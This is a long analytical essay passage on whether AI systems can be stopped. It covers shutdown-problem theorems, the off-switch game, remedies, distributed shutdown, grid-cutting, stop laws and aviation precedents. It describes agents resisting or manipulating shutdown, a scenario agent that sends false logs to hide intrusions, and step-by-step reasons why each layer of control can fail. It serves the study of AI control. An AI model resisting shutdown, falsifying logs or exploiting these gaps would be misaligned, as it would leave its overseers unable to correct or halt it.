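One way to avoid the problem would be to make shutdown worth as much to the agent as finishing. If shutdown were also worth 10, the agent would get 10 whether or not the button was pressed, and would gain nothing by interfering. Soares and colleagues found that this needs careful balancing, because the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if it is worth too little and a reason to cause it if it is worth too much. Suppose shutdown were worth 14, and the agent could raise the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9. Leaving the button alone would be worth 12, and raising the probability would be worth 13.6. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately do harm to persuade its programmers to shut it down.

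A second theorem by Thornley suggests that the balance would be hard to keep. He imagines an agent that discovers facts. It can have a short run or a long one, and can find between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least between runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can compare every pair, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer one run to the other, and so will often have a preference about whether somebody presses the button. Thornley concludes that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a reason to interfere.

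### Could tampering cost too much?

Thornley doubts that the time and computing power needed to prevent a shutdown would deter an agent, because useful agents have to be patient. Suppose his fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, a level of patience he considers a low bar for usefulness. If it expects to be shut down before tomorrow's work, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent this and find the 101. A more patient agent will give up even more.

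Developers could instead train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley worries that this aversion might be too narrow or too weak. An agent that has learned not to block one button in training may not have learned to avoid decoys, threats or copies. A learned aversion worth 5 would be enough in the example above, where interfering gains the agent 3.2. It would not be enough if the agent came across a task worth 100, because interfering would then gain it 39.2.

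Soares and colleagues had earlier objected to writing penalties for deception into an agent's goals, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for deceptions that the definition doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never had an incentive to deceive, but in 2015 they had no design that met all their conditions.

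Thornley argues that nobody can yet be sure such an aversion would hold, not that it would fail. To be sure that an agent will not interfere with its shutdown button, developers must be sure that it violates at least one of the assumptions in his theorems, and he offers the theorems as a guide to which assumptions to try breaking. The theorems describe an agent with orderly preferences, so they apply to an AI model trained on text only to the extent that it behaves like such an agent.

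### The off-switch game

Thornley's agent learns nothing from a person's wish to stop it. In his model, a press of the shutdown button is an event that may happen to the agent, like a power cut. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite idea, that a person reaching for the switch gives the machine information.

In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan, and it can go ahead without asking, tell the human about the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets the plan proceed or switches the robot off, which is worth zero.

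Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the human knows the plan's value and never makes a mistake, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, because she would use it only to stop a bad plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains as long as it thinks the plan might turn out either good or bad.

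Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. The good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 7 − 13*e*. This falls below 1, the value of going ahead without waiting, once *e* is more than about 0.46. The result looks reassuring, because a human who errs that often is hardly better than a coin toss.

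It becomes much less reassuring if the robot is more confident that the plan is good. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the probability that the plan is good changes.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of going ahead | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | About 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | About 10% |
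| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | About 2% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan has a reason to bypass anyone who errs more than about once in fifty decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that a responsible car would not offer such a passenger an off switch. They are right about the toddler, but an overconfident machine would treat a competent adult the same way.

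### How human failures weaken the reason to defer

The off-switch game connects the accident record to the second view. People who expect AI to repeat old failures think nobody will press the button because humans are unreliable. In the game, that unreliability also gives the machine a reason not to wait for humans to decide.

The effect of human error depends on the kind of mistake. If the human never stops a plan, good or bad, deferring is worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as going ahead. Missed stops alone can therefore remove the whole benefit of deferring, but they cannot make it worse than going ahead. Needless stops can make it worse, and far fewer are enough when the human also misses bad plans. A human who catches every bad plan could stop more than four in five good plans before the robot did better without her. If she missed 80 percent of the bad plans, she could stop only about one good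 plan in six.

Most of the recorded failures are missed or late stops, as at Davis station and Knight Capital. By this arithmetic, a machine would gain little from deferring to people who fail in this way, so a modest number of needless stops, or a small loss from delay, would be enough to outweigh that gain. Knight's engineers also made a worse kind of error when their attempted fix spread the fault. A machine that understood the fault and cared only about Knight's interests would have had good reason to block the fix.

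My calculation uses a flat error rate, which is harsher than the model in the paper. 

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and such a person would rarely let through a plan worth −20. What happened at Davis station is a reason to doubt that assumption, because riders walked past the button even though a man's life was at stake. In either version, the machine's own estimate of how reliable people are is what matters, and that estimate could be too high or too low.

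Later researchers have found other conditions under which the result can fail. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that when the human's rationality is limited, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each know things that the other doesn't, and giving either of them more information can make the machine defer less, even if the human is perfectly rational. People most need a working off switch when programmers have made a mistake, but Carey (2018) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that mistakes in specifying what the machine should value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

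### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these arguments leave out important premises. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) addresses a narrower claim than the one at issue here: that it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He expects even skeptics to grant that some AI systems will resist shutdown in some situations, and he thinks the experiments so far are too limited to show much more.

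Thorstad's first objection, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that agents can have more than one goal. Staying on may help an agent finish its task, but if the agent also values human wishes or welfare, staying on against orders may be a bad choice overall. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

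In the earlier example, suppose the agent puts a value of 5 on respecting people's wishes about the button. Interfering is then worth 4.2, and leaving the button alone is still worth 6. Thorstad and Thornley agree about the arithmetic, but disagree about whether developers should expect an agent to have such a value without special effort, and whether it would be strong enough. Thorstad argues that language models already understand a good deal about morality and what people mean by their instructions. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a model can recognize a bad reading of its instructions, but weak evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long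 task.

Thorstad's second objection is that a request changes an agent's preferences. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it, but once he says to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Thornley's theorem describes the preference before the request, and Thorstad argues that the preference after it is the one that matters in an emergency.

A request to shut down could change an agent's preference in two ways. First, it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the request convinces the agent from the earlier example that carrying on has a 20 percent chance of causing harm worth −50. Carrying on is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, which is less than the 2 it gets from shutting down, so it no longer has a reason to interfere. Second, an agent that cares about what people want will regard ignoring a request as worse than carrying on when nobody has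 asked it to stop. Such an agent would violate Thornley's third assumption, because it would care about the tampering itself.

The first of these is the logic of the off-switch game and has the same weakness, since the agent will learn little from a shutdown request if it thinks people often make such requests by mistake. The second would be more robust because it does not depend on how reliable people are, but it needs an agent that really cares about human wishes. Thornley's doubts about whether a trained aversion would be general and strong enough apply here too, although Thorstad thinks an agent that does not always do what we want is still far from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

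In Thorstad's revised version of the problem, a person may make a request before the agent decides what to do about the button. Even an agent that reliably obeyed requests might act before the request if it expected to be told to stop, by making the request less likely or ensuring that it had no effect.

Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or carry on in several ways. They assume that training could equally well have given it any set of goals that fits its behavior so far. For every set of goals that favors shutting down, there are others that favor one of the ways of carrying on, so the more ways there are to carry on, the less likely the agent is to shut down. Thorstad replies that lessons from training carry over to new situations, just as someone who has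 learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because it is new. He is probably right that the equal-likelihood assumption is too strong for current models, which do apply what they have learned to new cases. He still thinks it reasonable to worry that models get little practice with shutdown requests in training, and to give them more of it.

### What the remedies cost

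If resistance is less likely than the theorists fear, some of their remedies may be wasted effort. Thorstad's example is a method, published by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others in 2026, that trains agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent, trained this way, would still prefer five facts to four in a short run, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. That breaks the assumption that the agent can compare every pair, so Thornley's second theorem no longer applies.

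Cullen and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent moves around collecting coins and can press a button to make the game last longer, which keeps the agent running. The trained agents chose more or less at random between short and long games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they got.

Thorstad objects that a longer run is often better, and that an agent that ignores this will do worse. If the short game offered one coin and the long one offered 100, an ordinary agent would always choose the long game, while the trained agent would collect about 50 on average. Adding coins to the long game can make the gap as large as you like. He compares the trained agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying affects whether he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues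 acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

Some of this loss is by design, because an agent that will not work to prolong its own run gives up some of the benefits of a longer one. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely it is that the agent will resist being stopped and how much harm that would do, so Thorstad wants better evidence on both before developers accept it.

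Other remedies also have drawbacks. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but they think this danger is less serious than Soares and colleagues believed. In the off-switch game, designers can make a machine more willing to defer by making it less certain of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

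The game also suggests that people could address this without reducing the machine's performance, by getting better at judging when to stop it. A machine like the one in the game has more reason to wait for an operator's decision if she catches real problems and rarely stops it without cause. Most of the advice from high-reliability organizations would help operators do this. The exception may be letting anyone halt operations, which should reduce missed stops but may increase needless ones.

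## The view that AI adds activity spread across too many places

Thornley's agent has one shutdown button, and the robot in the off-switch game has one human who can switch it off. People who hold the third view doubt that real AI systems will be controlled from a single place. One company may have built the model, another may be using it, and a third may own the computers it runs on, while other copies run elsewhere. Stopping the activity in one of these places can work and still leave it going in the others, even if the system doesn't resist.

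Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a company can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull". President Trump's description of the stop in the same article, "We'll have a little gear. Boom.", is too simple for this reason.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, according to the sort of machine that people have to halt.

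| Kind of stop | Who may order it | What evidence justifies it | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (escalator) | Anyone present | A hazard that anyone can see | One press |
| Sequenced (process plant) | Trained operators, safety officials, courts | Readings that cross limits set in advance | Fixed stages, because an abrupt stop is dangerous |
| Networked (railway) | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Signals that a rulebook defines for each role | Driver and controllers coordinate the stop with the trains behind |
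| Distributed (AI agents) | Developer, user firm and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgment | Several sites, then whatever the agent has left running elsewhere |

A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. Cutting the power suddenly can cause the explosion or leak that the stop was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in stages that engineers planned in advance. Because this takes training, American federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Someone else may see the danger first. A worker who reasonably fears for his life can refuse to continue, but federal law does not let him shut down the unit. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in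 charge order one.

A stopped train is a hazard to the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, fixing detonators to the rail, which were small charges that exploded under the next train's wheels. A driver who heard one had to stop and, if no other signal followed, treat the silence as a danger signal, so trains stopped when communication broke down.

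When somebody pulls a modern passenger alarm between stations, the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or at the next platform, where people can get out. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked, but nobody told them it had. Seeing no response and unable to open the doors, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

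AI agents combine the difficulties of the plant and the railway. The last row of the table would be much the same for an agent that never resisted being stopped.

### Why a stop can fail when nothing resists it

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The firm can revoke the agent's passwords, the cloud company can turn off the server, and the model's developer can refuse to process the agent's requests. If the firm locks the agent out of its email but forgets about the agent's account with a supplier, the orders continue.

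Perez points out that a model's output does nothing until ordinary software acts on it, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will work "whatever the model produces". But this helps only if the people who hold the credentials know they need to act. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

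Each copy of a model can add another place where it would have to be stopped. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. A developer that keeps the file to itself can stop serving the model whenever it likes. If it licenses the weights to another firm, or somebody steals them, it can switch off only its own copies. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the file for anyone to download. It can take the file off its website later, but it can't recall the copies people already have, which can run without any connection to the developer.

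Courts and regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, so the commission relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had. The commission could get that statement from a single known company, but nobody could collect one from everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model. Some of them would also have trained the model further, which can make it hard to recognize.

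Extra copies do not always matter, though. If one firm's agent goes wrong because somebody gave it a bad instruction, stopping that agent is enough, even if the same model is running elsewhere. Copies matter when the fault is in the weights, or when the danger is what people can do with the model.

An agent can also leave tasks on machines that nobody has stopped. If it has scheduled a payment, the bank's computers will send the money even after the agent is stopped. Perez imagines an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Stopping it prevents further sales, but reversing the completed ones is slow and expensive. Somebody therefore has to find and cancel each task the agent has scheduled and each instruction it has sent.

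Dependence on an AI system affects the decision to stop it, which comes before any attempt to shut it down. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* points out that companies do not like to turn off their sources of revenue. Their customers may be even more reluctant. A hospital or port that has built its work around an AI system will want good evidence before agreeing to give it up, and a system that runs in more places will have more such customers.

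### Cutting the electricity

The usual answer to all this is that computers need power. Four political scientists, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, asked whether American officials could really use it. They treat cutting the power as the last of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

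1. The developer or the firm using the system detects the problem. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network or revokes its credentials. This fails if it has accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control.
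4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility. This fails if the operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time.
5. Officials make network companies disconnect the site. This fails if they miss a single path, and their legal powers are untested or a poor fit.
6. A utility or grid operator cuts the electricity. This fails if the site has backup power or the agent can use computers abroad.

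Colgan and colleagues chose a middle-range scenario, a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify, because officials might ignore legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. The license gives the developer no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new credentials under the firm's billing account. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong in its monitoring.

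The false logs belong to the second view because the agent falsifies them to avoid being caught. The license does not belong to it, because it would leave the developer unable to stop the agent even if every log were accurate.

In this scenario, Colgan and colleagues concluded, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) says the obstacle is mainly legal, because the rules for the power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court order might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues list five ways they think a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty physically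 locating the agent, legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power on the site.

Backup power is the best documented of these. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which it kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. This has happened more than once in northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centers. In July 2024 equipment failed on a transmission line there, and 60 data centers that had been drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to their own generators at once, according to Quartz (2026). Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environmental agency, reports that data centers ran on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025 after a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County.

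The 2024 event also shows that disconnecting many data centers at once can endanger the grid. So much demand vanished so suddenly that the grid operator and the local utility had to scramble to prevent blackouts across the region. Disconnecting one building would be much safer, but officials would have to disconnect a whole cluster in stages, as operators do when they close a refinery.

Cutting grid power also has limited use against an uncooperative data center, because the operator can keep the generators running. The data center would then depend on its fuel supply, which may be useful, but the cut would not stop anything that day. An operator who is willing to help can turn off the servers, so nobody needs to touch the grid. Colgan and colleagues themselves call the grid a weak backstop at best, and they limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. Running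 a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a model could run in many more places than it could be trained, most of them smaller and harder to see.

### When the stop itself does damage

A shutdown wide enough to stop every copy of an AI system would also stop many other things. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers extreme cases, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. He warns that shutting down digital infrastructure could wreck supply chains, and that shutting down power could cut off life-support equipment. Rebuilding could be slow, because officials could not safely switch everything back on until they had dealt with the AI system, which might have left dormant copies on other devices.

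Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like those in stock markets, for accidents such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow. If a system deliberately undermines control, he recommends that officials escalate in steps and hold each measure until they have verified the result. In the worst class of incident, they would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

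The scheme depends on officials knowing which kind of incident they face, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. A quick reset would be the wrong response to a system that anticipated it. He shows that the larger shutdowns could do severe harm but doesn't estimate how much, so his argument doesn't help anyone decide when to accept that harm.

Smaller stops have done damage. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the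 derailment and fire killed 47 people. Canada's transport ministry responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

Gruetzemacher's most practical suggestion is to prepare for shutting AI down as well as for AI itself. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that hospitals, food supplies and power can survive it. A needless shutdown does more harm when many people depend on the system, so the fear of needless stops that led Uber to hold back its brakes would be stronger with widely used AI.

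### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped serving two widely discussed models within hours. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

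The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards, but it published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic complied, though it objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a new filter to block the method and restored access in stages. Fable was available worldwide again on July 1.

This is strong evidence that having users all over the world does not make it difficult to stop a *hosted* model, which users reach over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. Every request went through Anthropic, which could refuse them all. The partial stop that the government had asked for was harder. Anthropic could not carry it out, so the cyber-defenders lost Mythos along with everyone else.

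The Fable case is weaker evidence about halting a system that is doing harm. No agent was operating outside its developer's control, so nobody needed to cancel its payments or trace its accounts. Anthropic disagreed with the order but was willing and able to comply, whereas the developer in the Brown scenario has no control over the system. Anthropic also argued that other public models had comparable abilities. If it was right, anyone who wanted those abilities for a bad purpose could have switched to a competitor and continued the activity that worried the government. The order would have achieved little against an open-weight model, because the developer could have stopped distributing the file but could not have stopped people from using copies they already had.

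### How laws picture the stop

The Commerce Department used an export-control measure because the United States has no law designed for stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. The table shows five of the seven, along with the best-known American bill.

| Law or bill | Who could stop what | Status |
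|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it | In force, but the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of central agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | Provision dates from 2020 |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Companies must act after a serious incident; agencies can require suspension or recall | In force since March 2026 |
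| China, measures on human-like AI services | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat; regulators can order a stop | In force since July 2026 |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Developers must revoke the license of a business that disables the labeling of AI content | Operative since August 2026 |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut a system down | Introduced in July 2026; not law as of October 4 |

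The last two of the seven are China's 2023 rules on generative AI and South Korea's newer AI act. They let regulators suspend a service or order a company to end a violation. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system while it is running. Under the Californian law, a binding stop may have little effect, because the business loses its license but the AI system keeps running for every other customer.

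Article 14(4)(e) comes closest to the escalator's stop button. The company that supplies a high-risk system must build in a stop, and the organization using it must appoint people who can use it. Perez objects that the act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again, and that it gives public authorities no power over the button. The article is also written for one system with one overseer. If an agent works through five companies' services, a lawful stop button at one of them might not stop its activity at the other four.

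No one will know for some time how well the article works. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A different article lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power would suit a case like Fable's, but recalling an open-weight model would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

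The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut a system down. This assumes the developer is able to stop the model, which is fair for a hosted model but not in the Brown scenario. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals have concentrated on who should decide to stop a system and neglected how anyone would carry out the decision.

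Opponents of the bill fear that the kill switch itself would cause harm, as in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). One real risk is that the wrong person will use it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. When a stop order has to pass through more companies, more of them must be able to tell a genuine order from a fake.

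Perez's count probably makes governments look weaker than they are, because it leaves out laws that regulate an older activity in which AI now plays a part, such as vehicle codes. California used its power over driverless cars to suspend the taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The June order was not a stop law either. Governments can often find a power to use against a company they can identify, but they have much less to use against an activity with no central company.

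### Whether any of this is new

Earlier technologies were spread out too, and people learned to stop them. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, China grounded the model on March 11, 2019, European regulators on March 12 and the United States on March 13. They did so even though airlines in many countries owned the planes and investigators had not yet established the cause. The American order let planes in the air continue to their next planned landing. It lasted until November 2020, when regulators specified the repairs each plane needed before it could fly again. A grounding on that scale is possible because airliners are few and easy to find, and no one can copy them quickly.

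In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars without taking any off the road, by sending a software update that added warnings and restrictions to the Autosteer feature. It could do this because it had kept a connection to every car it sold. Developers of hosted models also keep this kind of connection, but the developer of an open-weight model has no connection to the copies people download.

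Railways and power grids suggest that being spread out is not the main obstacle to stopping a system. The Virginia grid serves a huge area, but when it suffered the serious shock of suddenly losing 60 data centers, its operators could see what was happening and had the authority to respond. Railways had controllers, signal boxes and a common rule book. They also treated silence as a sign of danger, which made a lost connection safe. Companies could apply the same rule to AI agents by issuing credentials that expire unless somebody renews them. An agent that lost touch with its owner would then lose its access, at least to the accounts the owner knew about.

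No one is in the controller's position for AI agents, although governments could create one for the large data centers and cloud companies. Open-weight models are a harder case. The nearest precedent for them may be leaked private pictures, or botnets, networks of hijacked computers that authorities have shut down with court orders. In 2011 an English court barred unidentified people from distributing intimate images taken from a woman's missing phone. A 2025 US law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request and requires them to look for identical copies. These measures slow the spread but don't get the pictures back. The equivalent for AI would be an order to the websites that host models for download. No instrument in Perez's survey is aimed at those sites, and an order to them would not affect copies already downloaded.

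## Whether earlier machines and programs ever worked against being stopped

The escalator, the trading router and Uber's car did nothing to oppose the people who needed to stop them. But autopilots have worked against pilots, and people have written programs that shut down the software meant to remove them. These cases make history a better guide to the second view's main worry, a system that acts against its own halt. Some of those programs also spread to millions of computers, so they bear on the third view too.

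### The autopilot at Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was landing at Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to the official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996), he accidentally triggered the "go lever" at about 1,070 feet. This put the aircraft into go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust rose and the plane leveled off above its proper path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode, but neither of them managed it. Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, one of them switched on both autopilots, possibly hoping for help in getting back down. Because the aircraft was still in go-around mode, the autopilots steered for a climb.

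A pilot lowers the nose by pushing the control wheel forward, which moves the elevators, hinged flaps on the tail. The autopilot can also tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small rear wing that carries the elevators and has about three times their area. As the first officer pushed the wheel forward, the autopilots tilted the stabilizer to raise the nose, and within about 18 seconds it was close to its nose-up limit.

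FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains why pushing harder did not help. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot. In the landing and go-around modes, it moved only the elevators, and the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer however hard the pilot pushed. Airbus intended this to protect pilots from a malfunctioning autopilot. The manual warned that the pilot and autopilot could end up working against each other. But while the autopilot was on, the switches pilots normally used to adjust the stabilizer did not work, and no sound alerted them when it moved.

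After about thirty seconds the crew disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had left it. The captain took over at about 510 feet without realizing this. He could not keep the nose down and decided to abandon the landing after all. The added thrust pushed the nose up to about 53 degrees. The plane stalled and hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer's slip, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

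The autopilot opposed the first officer's steering, but it did not resist being stopped. Its software corrected for his push much as it would have corrected for a gust of wind, and it stopped as soon as the crew disconnected it. The pilots had trouble recognizing that they needed to disconnect it. The commission thought the captain either did not know the autopilots were on or believed he could go on overriding them. By the time they were off, the tail was already in a dangerous position. Similarly, payments scheduled by an AI agent can go out after somebody stops the agent.

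Airbus already knew of incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991 in which crews of its aircraft had pushed against an autopilot that was trimming the other way. In the 1991 case, near Moscow, the plane climbed steeply and stalled four times before the pilots recovered. They believed throughout that the autopilot was still on. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. It labeled the change "recommended", so China Airlines decided to wait until the flight computers needed repair. Regulators made the change mandatory after the crash.

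### Lion Air flight 610 and MCAS, 2018

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its flight-control software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. On this flight, the sensor reading was false. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the final report's finding that relying on a single sensor left MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.

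The captain brought the nose back up with the trim switches on his control wheel. This interrupted MCAS but also reset it, so MCAS pushed the nose down again about five seconds after he released the switches. That happened more than 20 times. Near the end he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the plane dived.

The Lion Air crew had a way to stop MCAS. Two cut-out switches between the pilots disconnected the motor that moved the stabilizer, and a pilot could then move the stabilizer with a hand wheel. Boeing's checklist for a "runaway stabilizer" called for this. Another crew had the same trouble on the aircraft's previous flight. They eventually noticed the stabilizer moving, used the switches and flew on with the hand wheel, according to findings from the final report reproduced by AirInsight, an aviation analysis site. They did not record in the log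 that they had used the checklist, so the next crew did not learn of it. Barkett and colleagues, who use the MAX to illustrate Boeing's organizational failings, write that the pilots of both crashed flights were unable to override MCAS. That describes how the flights ended, but it makes the software sound harder to stop than it was in the Lion Air case.

The Lion Air pilots' main difficulty was recognizing the fault. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reported that investigators told victims' families the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond. Boeing had also assumed, following official guidance, that pilots would react within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

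In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cut-out switches. By then MCAS had already moved the stabilizer a long way, and the plane was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. As at Nagoya, the stop worked but did not undo what the software had already done.

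MCAS comes somewhat closer to resistance than the A300's autopilot, because the pilots' corrections reset it to act again, but it did nothing to keep the crew from using the cut-out switches. Both systems were holding to a target, and they corrected a person's opposing input as they would any other deviation. This only slightly resembles the reason theorists give for a capable system to resist, since neither system could represent being switched off.

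### The Morris worm, 1988

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one in November 1988. He tried to limit it to one copy per machine by having it check whether a computer already had a copy. He worried that other programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

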